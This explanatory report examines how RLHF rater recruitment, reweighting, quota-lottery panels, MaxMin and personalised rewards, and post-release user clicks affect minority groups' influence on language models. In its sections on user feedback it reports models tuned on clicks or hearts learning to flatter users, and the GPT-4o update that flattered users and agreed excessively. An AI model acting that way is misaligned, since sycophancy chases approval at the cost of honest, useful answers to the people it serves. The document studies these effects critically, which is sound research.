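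Asking the same raters again is a useful check. A rater who gives a different answer each time is probably guessing or not paying attention. If she gives the same answer, and other members of her community independently agree with her, her answer is much harder to call a mistake. Raters' written explanations can also help, and Munir and colleagues describe methods that use them to distinguish real agreement from careless clicking.

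Sometimes the question is incomplete, as with the Portuguese word that is a slur in Brazil but not in Portugal. The developer should ask how people in a particular country would take the word and keep each country's answers separate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the majority can also be wrong, because raters may reward a confident answer even when it is false. More ratings cancel out random slips but not a mistake that many raters share. If 58% of raters prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth, the tuned model in the earlier example will give the falsehood 96% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about distress among raters, which could push many of their judgements the same way if they work under the same conditions. That argument is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show how common the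 problem is.

The gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings is harder to classify because two different explanations would produce the same ratings. Munir and colleagues cite research in which raters were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and women may likewise notice insults that men miss, in which case the men are making an error. Or the men may notice the insults but mind them less, which is a difference in values.

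The developer's choice should also depend on why it asks people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating raters' answers as evidence from treating raters as having the authority to decide. If the ratings are evidence about which responses hurt women, the developer should rely on the best-informed raters, who may well be women, and revise the labels if better evidence turns up. If women have authority over how a model talks about them, their answers count even when an expert disagrees.

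Raters' authority over the model also has limits. Some PRISM participants wanted models that sound human, despite evidence that this can harm users, and others wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them. A sincere preference can still be bad for the person who holds it or for somebody else. A developer may reasonably refuse to train on a preference for abuse, however many people share it, but it should say openly that it is overruling its raters rather than claim to be correcting their mistakes.

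The best argument for following the majority is that a model often has to give one answer, and the majority's choice will satisfy the most people. This is most convincing when different people lose each time, since someone outvoted on the length of answers may be in the majority on their tone. It is much weaker when the same community keeps losing, because its members then get a worse product every time. Panels, reweighting and separate rewards for each group are attempts to prevent this. Even without them, a developer can use a stronger penalty so that a 58% majority does not get its way 96% of the time.

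## Ways to give smaller groups weight in training

A developer can change how much each group counts by giving some people's ratings more weight than others', choosing the raters by lottery, tuning the model for whichever group it serves worst, or learning separate rewards for groups or individuals. A stronger penalty in tuning doesn't change how much each group counts.

### Reweighting to population shares

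Survey statisticians have long corrected lopsided samples with weights. The method needs only two figures for each group:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Suppose 1,000 people rate a model's responses, and 50 of them belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each of the other 950 gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The group now has 200 of the 1,000 units of weight, or 20%, which matches its share of the population.

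The correction reduces precision because the total depends heavily on a few people. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 1,000²/(50 × 4² + 950 × 0.84²), or about 680. If only ten raters came from the group, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 215.

Weighting also doesn't add people to the sample. The group is still represented by the same 50 people, and the margin of error for its own opinion is still 14 percentage points. If most of the 50 are students, weighting makes the students count four times as much without adding the views of the group's older members. Weighting did not prevent the Facebook survey from overestimating vaccination by 17 percentage points.

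Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested whether weighting helps a model that learns from the ratings, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and used these labels to simulate a population split equally between lenient and strict raters. Lenient raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters were more likely by the same amount. An unbalanced training set had six lenient labels and three strict labels per tweet. The formula gives each lenient label a weight of 0.75 and each strict label a weight of 1.5, so the researchers copied every strict label once to match this one-to-two ratio.

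Models trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying the labels brought the error back to about the level of a balanced sample. Copying made little difference to the models' yes-or-no classifications, so a developer who checks only those could miss both the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, copying did not help on the full test set, probably because the original raters rarely applied that label, but it showed signs of helping on the tweets people disagreed about most.

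The simulation tested the method under favorable conditions. The researchers removed strict labels at random, and the ones they kept were typical of the strict type, whereas real recruitment seldom loses people at random.

### Panels drawn by quota lottery

Some governments convene citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery chooses ordinary people to discuss a policy and quotas make the assembly resemble the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used such a lottery to choose raters, a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO.

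One study looked for a panel that matched US adults among the 1,394 people with usable ratings in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings. It set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each share to miss its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

Many sets of 145 people would satisfy these quotas. A program sets each possible panel's probability in the lottery so that the person least likely to be chosen has the highest possible chance. It then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. Two people with the same seven traits always have the same chance.

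The developer can use the lottery in two ways. In the hard version, it draws one panel, trains only on the members' choices and counts each member equally. In the soft version, it keeps everyone's choices but weights each person by their chance of selection, so someone with a 60% chance counts six times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft version's training goal equals the average of the hard version's goals over all the panels the lottery might draw.

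They used DPO to tune three of Meta's Llama models, and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For the largest Llama model, training on feedback from the 145-person panel beat training on the full pool in 62% of comparisons, with a tenth as many preference pairs. Soft weighting beat the full pool in 52%. Training on feedback from the 230 people in PRISM's own US sample came second overall, and the panel beat it in 58% of comparisons.

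The panel's balanced make-up does not easily explain the gap between the two versions, because soft weighting should have captured much of the same benefit. The smaller dataset may have helped through repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so on average the panel's choices came up about twenty times each and the full pool's only twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the training so that the models' weights changed by similar amounts, the ranking stayed the same, but the panel's choices still came up about a dozen times each. They also drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. A model trained on 145 people picked purely at random would show how much the quotas contribute, but the comparison did not include one.

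The researchers also didn't ask any Americans which answers they preferred. GPT-5.2 did all the judging, and all the models came from one family. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recruited in the United States, and 27 came from Britain, so a married Christian graduate from Manchester could fill a seat meant to reflect people like her in Ohio. A lottery also gives very small groups few seats. A community that is 1% of the population gets one or two on a panel of 145.

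### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Both weighting and quotas usually aim at proportional influence, which still lets a majority win. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, changed the goal of tuning instead. Their method gives each group its own reward model and maximises

lowest group's average score − β × distance from the starting model

The developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person, but doesn't need anyone's age or ethnicity. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. It then assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters' choices, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. During tuning, the program repeatedly checks which group has the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

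Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters with opposing tastes. They first trained a single reward model on everyone's choices. With equal groups, it predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than a coin toss. They then tuned language models and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of the starting model. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the tuned models won this often:

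| Method | Ratio of first group to second | Wins by first group's taste | Wins by second group's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Single reward | 1 to 1 | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin | 1 to 1 | 57% | 57% |

The MaxMin models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. Against that row, the second group gains about 4 points rather than 12. With only 50 test instructions, a difference that small could be chance.

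The method also works poorly for minorities that supply few ratings. Each reward model learns only from its own group's ratings, so with too few it is inaccurate, and the language model is then trained to maximise the wrong thing. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) identifies this weakness and proposes a reward model that first learns a small set of features from everyone's ratings, such as how correct or concise a response is. It then learns how much weight each group gives those features, which takes much less data than learning a whole reward model for each group.

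They tested both methods on writing film reviews and solving school maths problems. The scores below measure how well the responses suited a simulated minority. The last row comes from a model tuned on the groups' true preferences, which no real developer would know.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
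| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The largest reported gain, about 20 percentage points, came in the maths test with a 5% minority, where SharedRep's responses beat the true-preference model's 25% of the time and MaxMin's beat them only 5% of the time. But once the minority supplied 15% of the maths data, MaxMin did better, perhaps because the group then had enough data for its own reward model. MaxMin's maths scores were also erratic, and were lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. Mukherjee and colleagues designed their artificial groups to share a preference, for concise reviews or correct answers, and their method exploits such shared preferences, so a community whose tastes have little in common with the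 majority's would gain less.

Both methods have practical costs. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a cheaper alternative, describes training with MaxMin as unstable and expensive.

MaxMin compares scores between groups, but the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gaps between scores within a group. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's scores, and the ratings can't show which choice is right. In the earlier pooled-ratings example, group 1 scores response A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and group 2 scores B above A by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If the developer sets each group's average score for the two responses to zero, MaxMin trains the model to produce A and B equally often. If the developer instead sets each group's score for its less preferred response to zero, the groups' average scores over the model's responses are equal when 0.85a = 2.20(1 − a), where a is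 the fraction of responses that are A, so the model produces A 72% of the time.

MaxMin can also give a few people a great deal of influence. If 1% of raters dislike everything the model can write, their score stays the lowest, and tuning continues to optimize only for their preferences.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

MaxMin still produces one model for everybody. A developer could instead keep the rewards separate and give each group or user responses that suit them.

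In a simulation with 60 artificial raters, Gopinadh and colleagues grouped the raters into three clusters by the responses they had chosen and trained a reward model for each cluster. Compared with a single reward model, this raised overall accuracy from 47% to 68% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 16 points to 10. The group that the single model had served best improved least and ended up with the lowest accuracy of the three. The researchers did not tune a language model with any of these reward models.

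*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) modifies a common tuning method in which the model writes several responses to a request and those that score above the set's average are reinforced. The new version instead compares each response's score with the scores of past responses for the user's preference group. If a group's average has been 0.3 and every new response scores 0.5, the standard method reinforces none of them, while the new one reinforces them all. When models had to guess which of four films a user would watch next, accuracy was 65.8% with the new method and 63.8% with the old one. The new method needs a group label for each user, or enough history to assign one.

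The most extreme form of separation gives each person their own reward. Few people supply enough ratings to train a reward model from scratch, so these methods build each person's reward from shared parts, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains. For example, the model might score brevity, warmth and technical detail separately. A user's reward is then a weighted sum of the three scores, and a few of the user's choices may be enough to estimate the weights.

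A handful of choices may not be enough even for that. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a range of plausible preferences for each user and relies less on uncertain estimates. This method predicted choices better than the methods it was compared with on three benchmarks, including PRISM.

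A method can still beat its rivals without learning anything about individuals, if it is better at learning what most people like. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested for this by splitting each user's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then predicting choices with and without the personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the 200 people in the test had typically made 225 comparisons each. For new users, a personal part learned from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. There was no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

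The method can find strong personal preferences. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real people's preferences may be weaker or may change with the subject. For example, someone may want blunt advice about her code but gentle advice about her marriage. Eldagla and colleagues tested only one way of representing a person, so they have not ruled out other kinds of personalisation. But their result is a reason to doubt that a few ratings per person are enough for a model to reflect a minority's preferences instead of the average.

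The case for personalising is still strong in principle. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalising helps people with unusual preferences without making the model worse for anyone else. This is plausible for length, formality and technical depth, but much less so when the response is about other people. A user who enjoys jokes about disabled people would get more of them from a perfectly personalised model, and disabled people would have no say because they weren't in the conversation.

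Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which the model adapts to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that model constitutions and shared safety policies cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely. Even a developer that personalises everything else must therefore decide whose views count, and how much, when it sets the limits that no user can change.

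### Choosing the weights

The pooled-ratings example shows how much depends on that decision. Group 1 is 80% of the population and mostly prefers response A, while nine out of ten people in group 2 prefer B. With β at 0.1, these are the results as the developer gives group 2 more weight:

| Weight of group 2 | How often the model produces A | Chance that a member of group 1 gets her preferred response | Chance that a member of group 2 gets hers |
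|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 70% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 68% | 13% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 31% | 89% |

Suppose group 2 makes up 20% of the population but supplied only 5% of the raters. Reweighting its ratings to 20% barely helps its members, because they are still outvoted. Once their weight passes a third, the model switches to B, and group 1 mostly loses instead. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the share of the whole population that gets its preferred response to 42%, from 57% under population weights.

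No calculation can determine which of these rules is right. Population weights count every person equally, equal weights count every group equally, and MaxMin puts the worst-off group first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such rules as encoding "different normative priorities", and asks researchers to report who sets a model's safety limits and whether those limits suppress some populations more than others.

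Extra weight for a small group is easiest to defend when the stakes are unequal. If response A contains a word that group 2 experiences as a slur, and group 1 only finds A a little livelier than B, overriding a few preferences in group 1 does little harm by comparison. If the two responses differ only in length, it is hard to see why one person's taste should count four times as much as another's. Giving each group equal weight also makes the result depend on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer split group 1 into two halves with identical opinions, group 2's weight would fall from a half to a third, and the model would go from almost always producing B to producing each response equally often.

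### Are demographic traits good proxies for values?

Reweighting and quota lotteries require knowing each group's share of the population, so in practice the groups are census categories such as age and ethnicity. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

Demographic categories are poor predictors of what one person will say. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most about 3 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

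When the researchers told language models about the raters' demographic traits, predictions for individuals barely improved, but predictions of how a whole population would judge a text clearly improved. An individual's judgement contains a lot of personal variation that background can't explain. Averaging over n people reduces the variance from these personal differences to 1/n of its original size, while any systematic difference between groups remains. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who reweight by age or ethnicity, because weighting is meant to correct averages.

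Developers can learn more from people's past answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues trained models to predict a rater's answers from different kinds of information. Past ratings worked best, followed by short descriptions of the person's values, which another model had inferred from those ratings and which kept more than 70% of the useful information. Demographic traits usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Sorting raters into a few clusters by their values also predicted their answers better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

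Which trait matters depends on the question. *DVMap* (2026) found in World Values Survey data that religion, income or occupation predicted some values much better than country did. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, across Europe, country and a set of social traits explained similar amounts of the variation in how well language models matched individuals' values. A panel balanced only by nationality could therefore still be skewed on the questions that matter to its members.

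Developers who weighted raters by clusters of values instead of census categories would not know what share to give each cluster, because no census counts how many people prefer cautious answers. Clusters of a few thousand raters may also absorb an entire small community. Averages over many texts can hide the few for which a rater's trait is decisive. For example, a Portuguese speaker's nationality is almost useless for predicting how they will rate most sentences, but it matters a great deal for a word that is a slur only in Brazil.

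Demographic groups also have a claim to a say in training that doesn't depend on whether group membership predicts ratings. Blind people may reasonably want a say in how a model describes blindness even if their ratings are similar to everyone else's. To give them that say, a developer has to recruit enough blind raters to capture their disagreements with one another, because giving the existing raters a weight of 4 doesn't add anyone else's views.

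## How user feedback reinforces the majority after release

A developer can choose whom to recruit as raters and how much weight to give each group. After release, users decide for themselves whether to click a feedback button, write a complaint or stop using the model. Developers may train on the clicks, on the conversations of people who keep using the model, or on both. All of this data comes from people who use the current model, so they are the ones who influence the next.

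### Who clicks, and what a click measures

Most conversations leave no feedback. Users of Meta's AI chatbot had to press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they did this for only about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Someone who asked for a tax deadline, read it and left would probably not appear in this data.

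The design of the product also affects who responds. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products. Common problems included buttons that were hard to find, unclear wording and little benefit to the user. The review covered only products available in English, so it does not show how these tools work for people who use other languages.

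A click can also reflect something other than the quality of the response. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would react with a thumbs up, for example, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases:

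- Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the models favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so a model could predict clicks by recognising the type of conversation.
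- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat, and too little on the latest response.

The first bias could be especially harmful to people whose dialect the model interprets poorly, because the model should ask for clarification when their meaning is unclear.

Nie and colleagues decided not to tune their language model directly on predicted clicks. They kept trained annotators' preferences as the main signal and used the click predictions only to help select good responses as training examples. One reason was that people engaged less with the characters in the twelfth version than in the previous one, even though the twelfth version's responses scored higher on a reward model about 70% of the time.

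### What happens when developers train on clicks

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict how likely a response was to get one. They then tuned three versions of a Llama model. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from trained annotators' judgements, and two also used the heart reward, at different weights. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million requests.

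| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took the rate from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The tuned models were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues describe the method as maintaining helpfulness, which fits the lighter version much better than the heavier one. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so they do not measure how much less useful people found the responses.

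Heart reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already most common. This training therefore favours the majority of clicks, which can come from a small part of the public. Pooled ratings from recruited raters at least come from people who were paid to answer every question.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Frik and colleagues, the company listed an additional reward signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among the causes. This is direct evidence that user feedback can help make a widely used model worse. But OpenAI described the signal as one of several factors, so the case does not show how much damage the ratings would have done alone. It also does not show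 whether some groups of users suffered more than others.

### Correcting for who clicks

Clicks can also mislead a developer who uses them only to measure quality. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 7% of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 17.5% of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs down, the developer sees 42 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. Only 37.5% of the clicks are positive, although 60% of users are satisfied. A developer who knew the two response rates could divide 42 by 0.07 and 70 by 0.175 to recover the true counts of 600 and 400.

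The developer normally knows only how many people clicked. The same 42 and 70 clicks would appear if 840 users were satisfied and 5% of them clicked, while 44% of the other 160 did. The developer cannot tell from the clicks alone whether 37.5%, 60% or 84% of users are satisfied.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a correction that fills this gap with rough prior knowledge. They took 20,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored, and treated scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. They grouped the requests into 18 topics, dropped the half or so that didn't fit any topic, and simulated users who gave feedback at different rates. In the main test, 62.5% of responses were satisfactory.

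The correction assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Both rates can vary between topics. It then weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the clicks. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true figure, in percentage points:

| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond, at most | Simple average | Corrected estimate |
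|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the simple average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results start at 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction made the estimate worse because it adjusted for a bias that did not exist. When the bias was large, the correction helped a great deal, but the estimate was still imprecise, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72% in the tenfold case. A developer could use such an estimate to distinguish a good product from a terrible one, but not to determine whether the latest version is 3 points better.

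The clicks were simulated, and GPT-4's scores stood in for people's satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% figure depends on the correction, so it cannot confirm that the correction works.

None of this shows whether some demographic groups click more than others. Morandi and Viswanathan divided conversations by topic, and Han and colleagues divided theirs by use, but neither study compared users by age, gender, ethnicity or language. If a community makes up 20% of users and its members click half as often as everyone else, it supplies only 11% of the clicks. Reweighting could restore its share if the developer knew which clicks came from the community. Reweighting would not help if members tended to give a thumbs up out of politeness, because their clicks would then mean something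 different from other users' clicks.

Reweighting also cannot recover reactions to responses that nobody saw. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. They discuss systems that recommend videos or products, but the same problem affects chatbots. If a tuned model gives the majority's preferred response 96% of the time, users can react to the alternative in only 40 of every 1,000 responses.

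### How departures make the next model worse

Nie and colleagues adjusted their training samples to match the languages and regions in user traffic, or targets they had set in advance. Matching traffic keeps the sample faithful to current users, but it leaves out people who have already given up. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how this can create a feedback loop. A group that gets worse service loses more users, so it supplies less data, and the next model serves it worse still. They describe the number of users in each group with one rule:

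next users = current users × retention + new arrivals

Retention is the fraction of users who stay, and it falls as the model's error for users rises. In each round, the developer trains a new model to minimise the average error across current users. This creates a feedback loop that requires only the users' own data, though text that users publish elsewhere can also create loops.

In the simplest example, the model is a single number that everyone receives. One group needs +1 and the other needs −1. A user's error is the squared difference between the model's number and the number she needs, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−error). With 1,000 users in each group, the best number is 0. Everyone's error is then 1, and about 368 users in each group stay. If 632 new users join each group each round, both groups remain at 1,000.

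Now suppose chance gives the +1 group 1,050 users and the −1 group 950, so that the first has 52.5% of the total. The number that minimises the average error is 0.05. The larger group's error falls to 0.95², or 0.90, and the smaller group's rises to 1.05², or 1.10. About 40.6% of the larger group and 33.2% of the smaller one stay. After 632 people join each, the groups have 1,058 and 948 users, and the larger group's share is 52.8%. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

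| Round | Users in larger group | Users in smaller group | Larger group's share | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,050 | 950 | 52.5% | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1,058 | 948 | 52.8% | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1,158 | 888 | 56.6% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1,534 | 777 | 66.4% | 0.45 | 1.76 |
| 30 | 2,920 | 687 | 81% | 0.15 | 2.62 |

Over these thirty rounds, the total number of users rises from 2,000 to about 3,600 and the average error falls from 1.00 to 0.62, but the smaller group's error more than doubles. A developer who watched only the first two figures would think the product was improving. If the process continues, the model's number approaches +1 and the smaller group's error approaches 4. Fewer than 2% of that group's members then stay for another round, so almost all of its members are new.

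At first, the imbalance grows by about 10% per round. A group that is 5% larger than before has 5% more people who might stay, and its lower error makes each of them about 10% more likely to stay. As a result, about 15% more people stay, which is three times the original imbalance. But those who stay make up only 1/e, or 37%, of a balanced group, and both groups get the same number of new arrivals, so the overall imbalance is multiplied by 3/e, or about 1.10.

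### When the loop starts and when it does not

Hashimoto and colleagues proved a more general condition. Suppose several groups have equal numbers of users and equal errors, and the error curves upwards as squared error does. The balance is unstable, so that a small disturbance grows, if

sensitivity of the model > number of groups × fraction who leave / rate at which retention falls as error rises

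The sensitivity measures how far the model shifts towards a group that grows, and how much this shift changes each group's error. In the example, moving the model's number slightly changes the two groups' errors in opposite directions, each at a rate of 2. The average error has a curvature (second derivative) of 2, so the sensitivity is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. On the right-hand side, 0.632 of users leave and retention falls at a rate of 0.368, so the value is 2 × 0.632/0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the balance is unstable.

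The example is a bad case because one number cannot suit both groups. A large speech recogniser can often fit two accents at once, so its sensitivity would be low, and a small difference in group size need not grow.

Faster departures can also weaken the loop. If retention were e^(−2 × error), about 86% of users in the balanced example would leave each round. Nearly everyone would be a new arrival, and because equal numbers join each group, the imbalance would shrink by about a third per round. This assumes people keep joining a service that most of them soon leave. In reality, those who leave might warn their friends, and arrivals would then fall too.

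Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, extended the theory to models that must satisfy a fairness rule. They studied two groups and assumed that when one group's share grows, the model serves that group better and the other worse. If the groups' starting sizes are proportional to their numbers of new arrivals and both groups are growing, a group whose share begins to fall will keep losing share. Several common fairness rules, such as approving the same fraction of each group, do not prevent this.

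To keep users from leaving, a fairness rule has to equalise whatever makes them leave. If one group is leaving because an assistant misunderstands its speech, refusing requests from that group and another equally often will not keep its members. Equal error rates might, but the developer first has to find out why people left, and users who have left are the hardest to ask.

### Training for the worst-served users without group labels

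Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require knowing who belongs to which group. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Their method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, chooses a threshold η and minimises

average of (error − η)², counting only errors above η

Examples with errors below the threshold have no effect on training, and those with the largest errors have the most. If the model serves a minority badly, many of the large errors will be on that minority's examples, so training shifts towards it. The developer sets the threshold according to the smallest group it wants to protect, or tries several values. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the average error of any group at least that large cannot exceed a related quantity, which the method keeps low.

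Suppose nine users need −1 and one needs +1. Ordinary training gives −0.8, so the nine each have an error of 0.04 and the tenth has an error of 3.24. With a threshold of 1, the new method gives 0, because any other number would push somebody's error above 1. Everyone's error is then 1, so the worst error falls by more than two thirds, but the average rises from 0.36 to 1. MaxMin, which tunes a model for the group with the lowest reward, also sacrifices average performance.

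The method's main weakness is that it gives extra weight to large errors whether they come from a neglected user or from a wrong transcript, a broken microphone, or someone who deliberately submits nonsense. Hashimoto and colleagues leave this problem open. They also advise against using the method for decisions about loans or crime, because the worst-served people in the data may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

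The researchers tested the new method on an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as someone types. They took 366,361 tweets as training data and divided them by estimated dialect into African American English and mainstream American English. They trained ten systems, using the ordinary and the new method at each of five shares of African American English, from 10% to 90%. They then assigned 1,000 crowdworkers to a system and a dialect, 50 for each combination. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

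The researchers put these answers into the retention rule to simulate what would happen over time. With the new method, the minority's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the fraction who would stay rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

This supports the claim that serving a dialect better makes people more willing to stay, but the test was artificial. The workers typed tweets they were given, and they were not chosen for speaking either dialect. Nobody used the systems long enough to show whether they would leave. The systems also predicted each word from only the previous one, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in current language models.

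### When users can switch to another provider

The loop is different when users can switch services. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several providers that each retrain on their own users. If groups move towards the provider with the lowest error for them, and every provider reduces error for its current users, the total error across all users never rises. In stable outcomes, each group generally ends up with a single provider.

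Retraining drove the minority away from a single provider, but two providers can split the market. With the groups at −1 and +1, retraining can move one provider to −1 and the other to +1, which gives each group its own service and reduces both groups' errors to zero.

A small group can still do badly if there are fewer providers than groups. Suppose there are two providers, and 45% of people need −1, 45% need +1 and 10% need 3. In one stable outcome, the first provider settles at −1 and the second at 1.36, the average of what its users need. The two large groups then have squared errors of 0 and 0.13, while the small group's is 2.68. The small group has no reason to switch, because the first provider would be even worse for it. In another stable outcome, the small group has a provider to itself and the two large groups share the other, each with a squared error of 1. The outcome depends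 on where the providers and users start.

Dean and colleagues also simulated 50 groups and gradually raised the number of providers from 2 to 50. Total error fell, but some groups' errors rose when a new provider arrived. In a second simulation, they used California census data to predict commuting times for six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the population. The groups again sorted themselves among three providers.

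These results come from proofs and simulations that don't account for the difficulty of learning from too little data. A few thousand speakers of a language might not supply enough recordings for a good model, even if they all joined the same provider, or enough revenue to keep that provider in business. People also choose services for reasons other than accuracy, such as price or what came with their phone. Te Hiku Media shows that a community can build its own speech recogniser, but it had tribal support and decades of recordings to start from. Dean and colleagues add that sorting may be undesirable where it matters that groups use the same service.

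### Evidence from deployed products

Meta's randomised test shows that training on hearts changes how a released model behaves. There is weaker evidence that dissatisfied users leave. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week:

| First-day feedback, 10 percentage points higher | Change in odds of still being active |
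|---|---|
| Share of hearts | +8% |
| Share of thumbs up | +5% |
| Share of thumbs down | −7% |

The comparison allowed for differences such as how many requests people made on the first day. But enthusiastic people may be more likely to both click and return, so the figures do not prove that better responses would have kept the others. They also do not show whether any group left more often than another.

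The last step of the loop, in which a group's departures raise the model's errors for that group, is the least certain. Hashimoto, Zhang, Dean and their colleagues all derive or simulate what happens after a group leaves. None of them observed this effect by following a released product through successive models.

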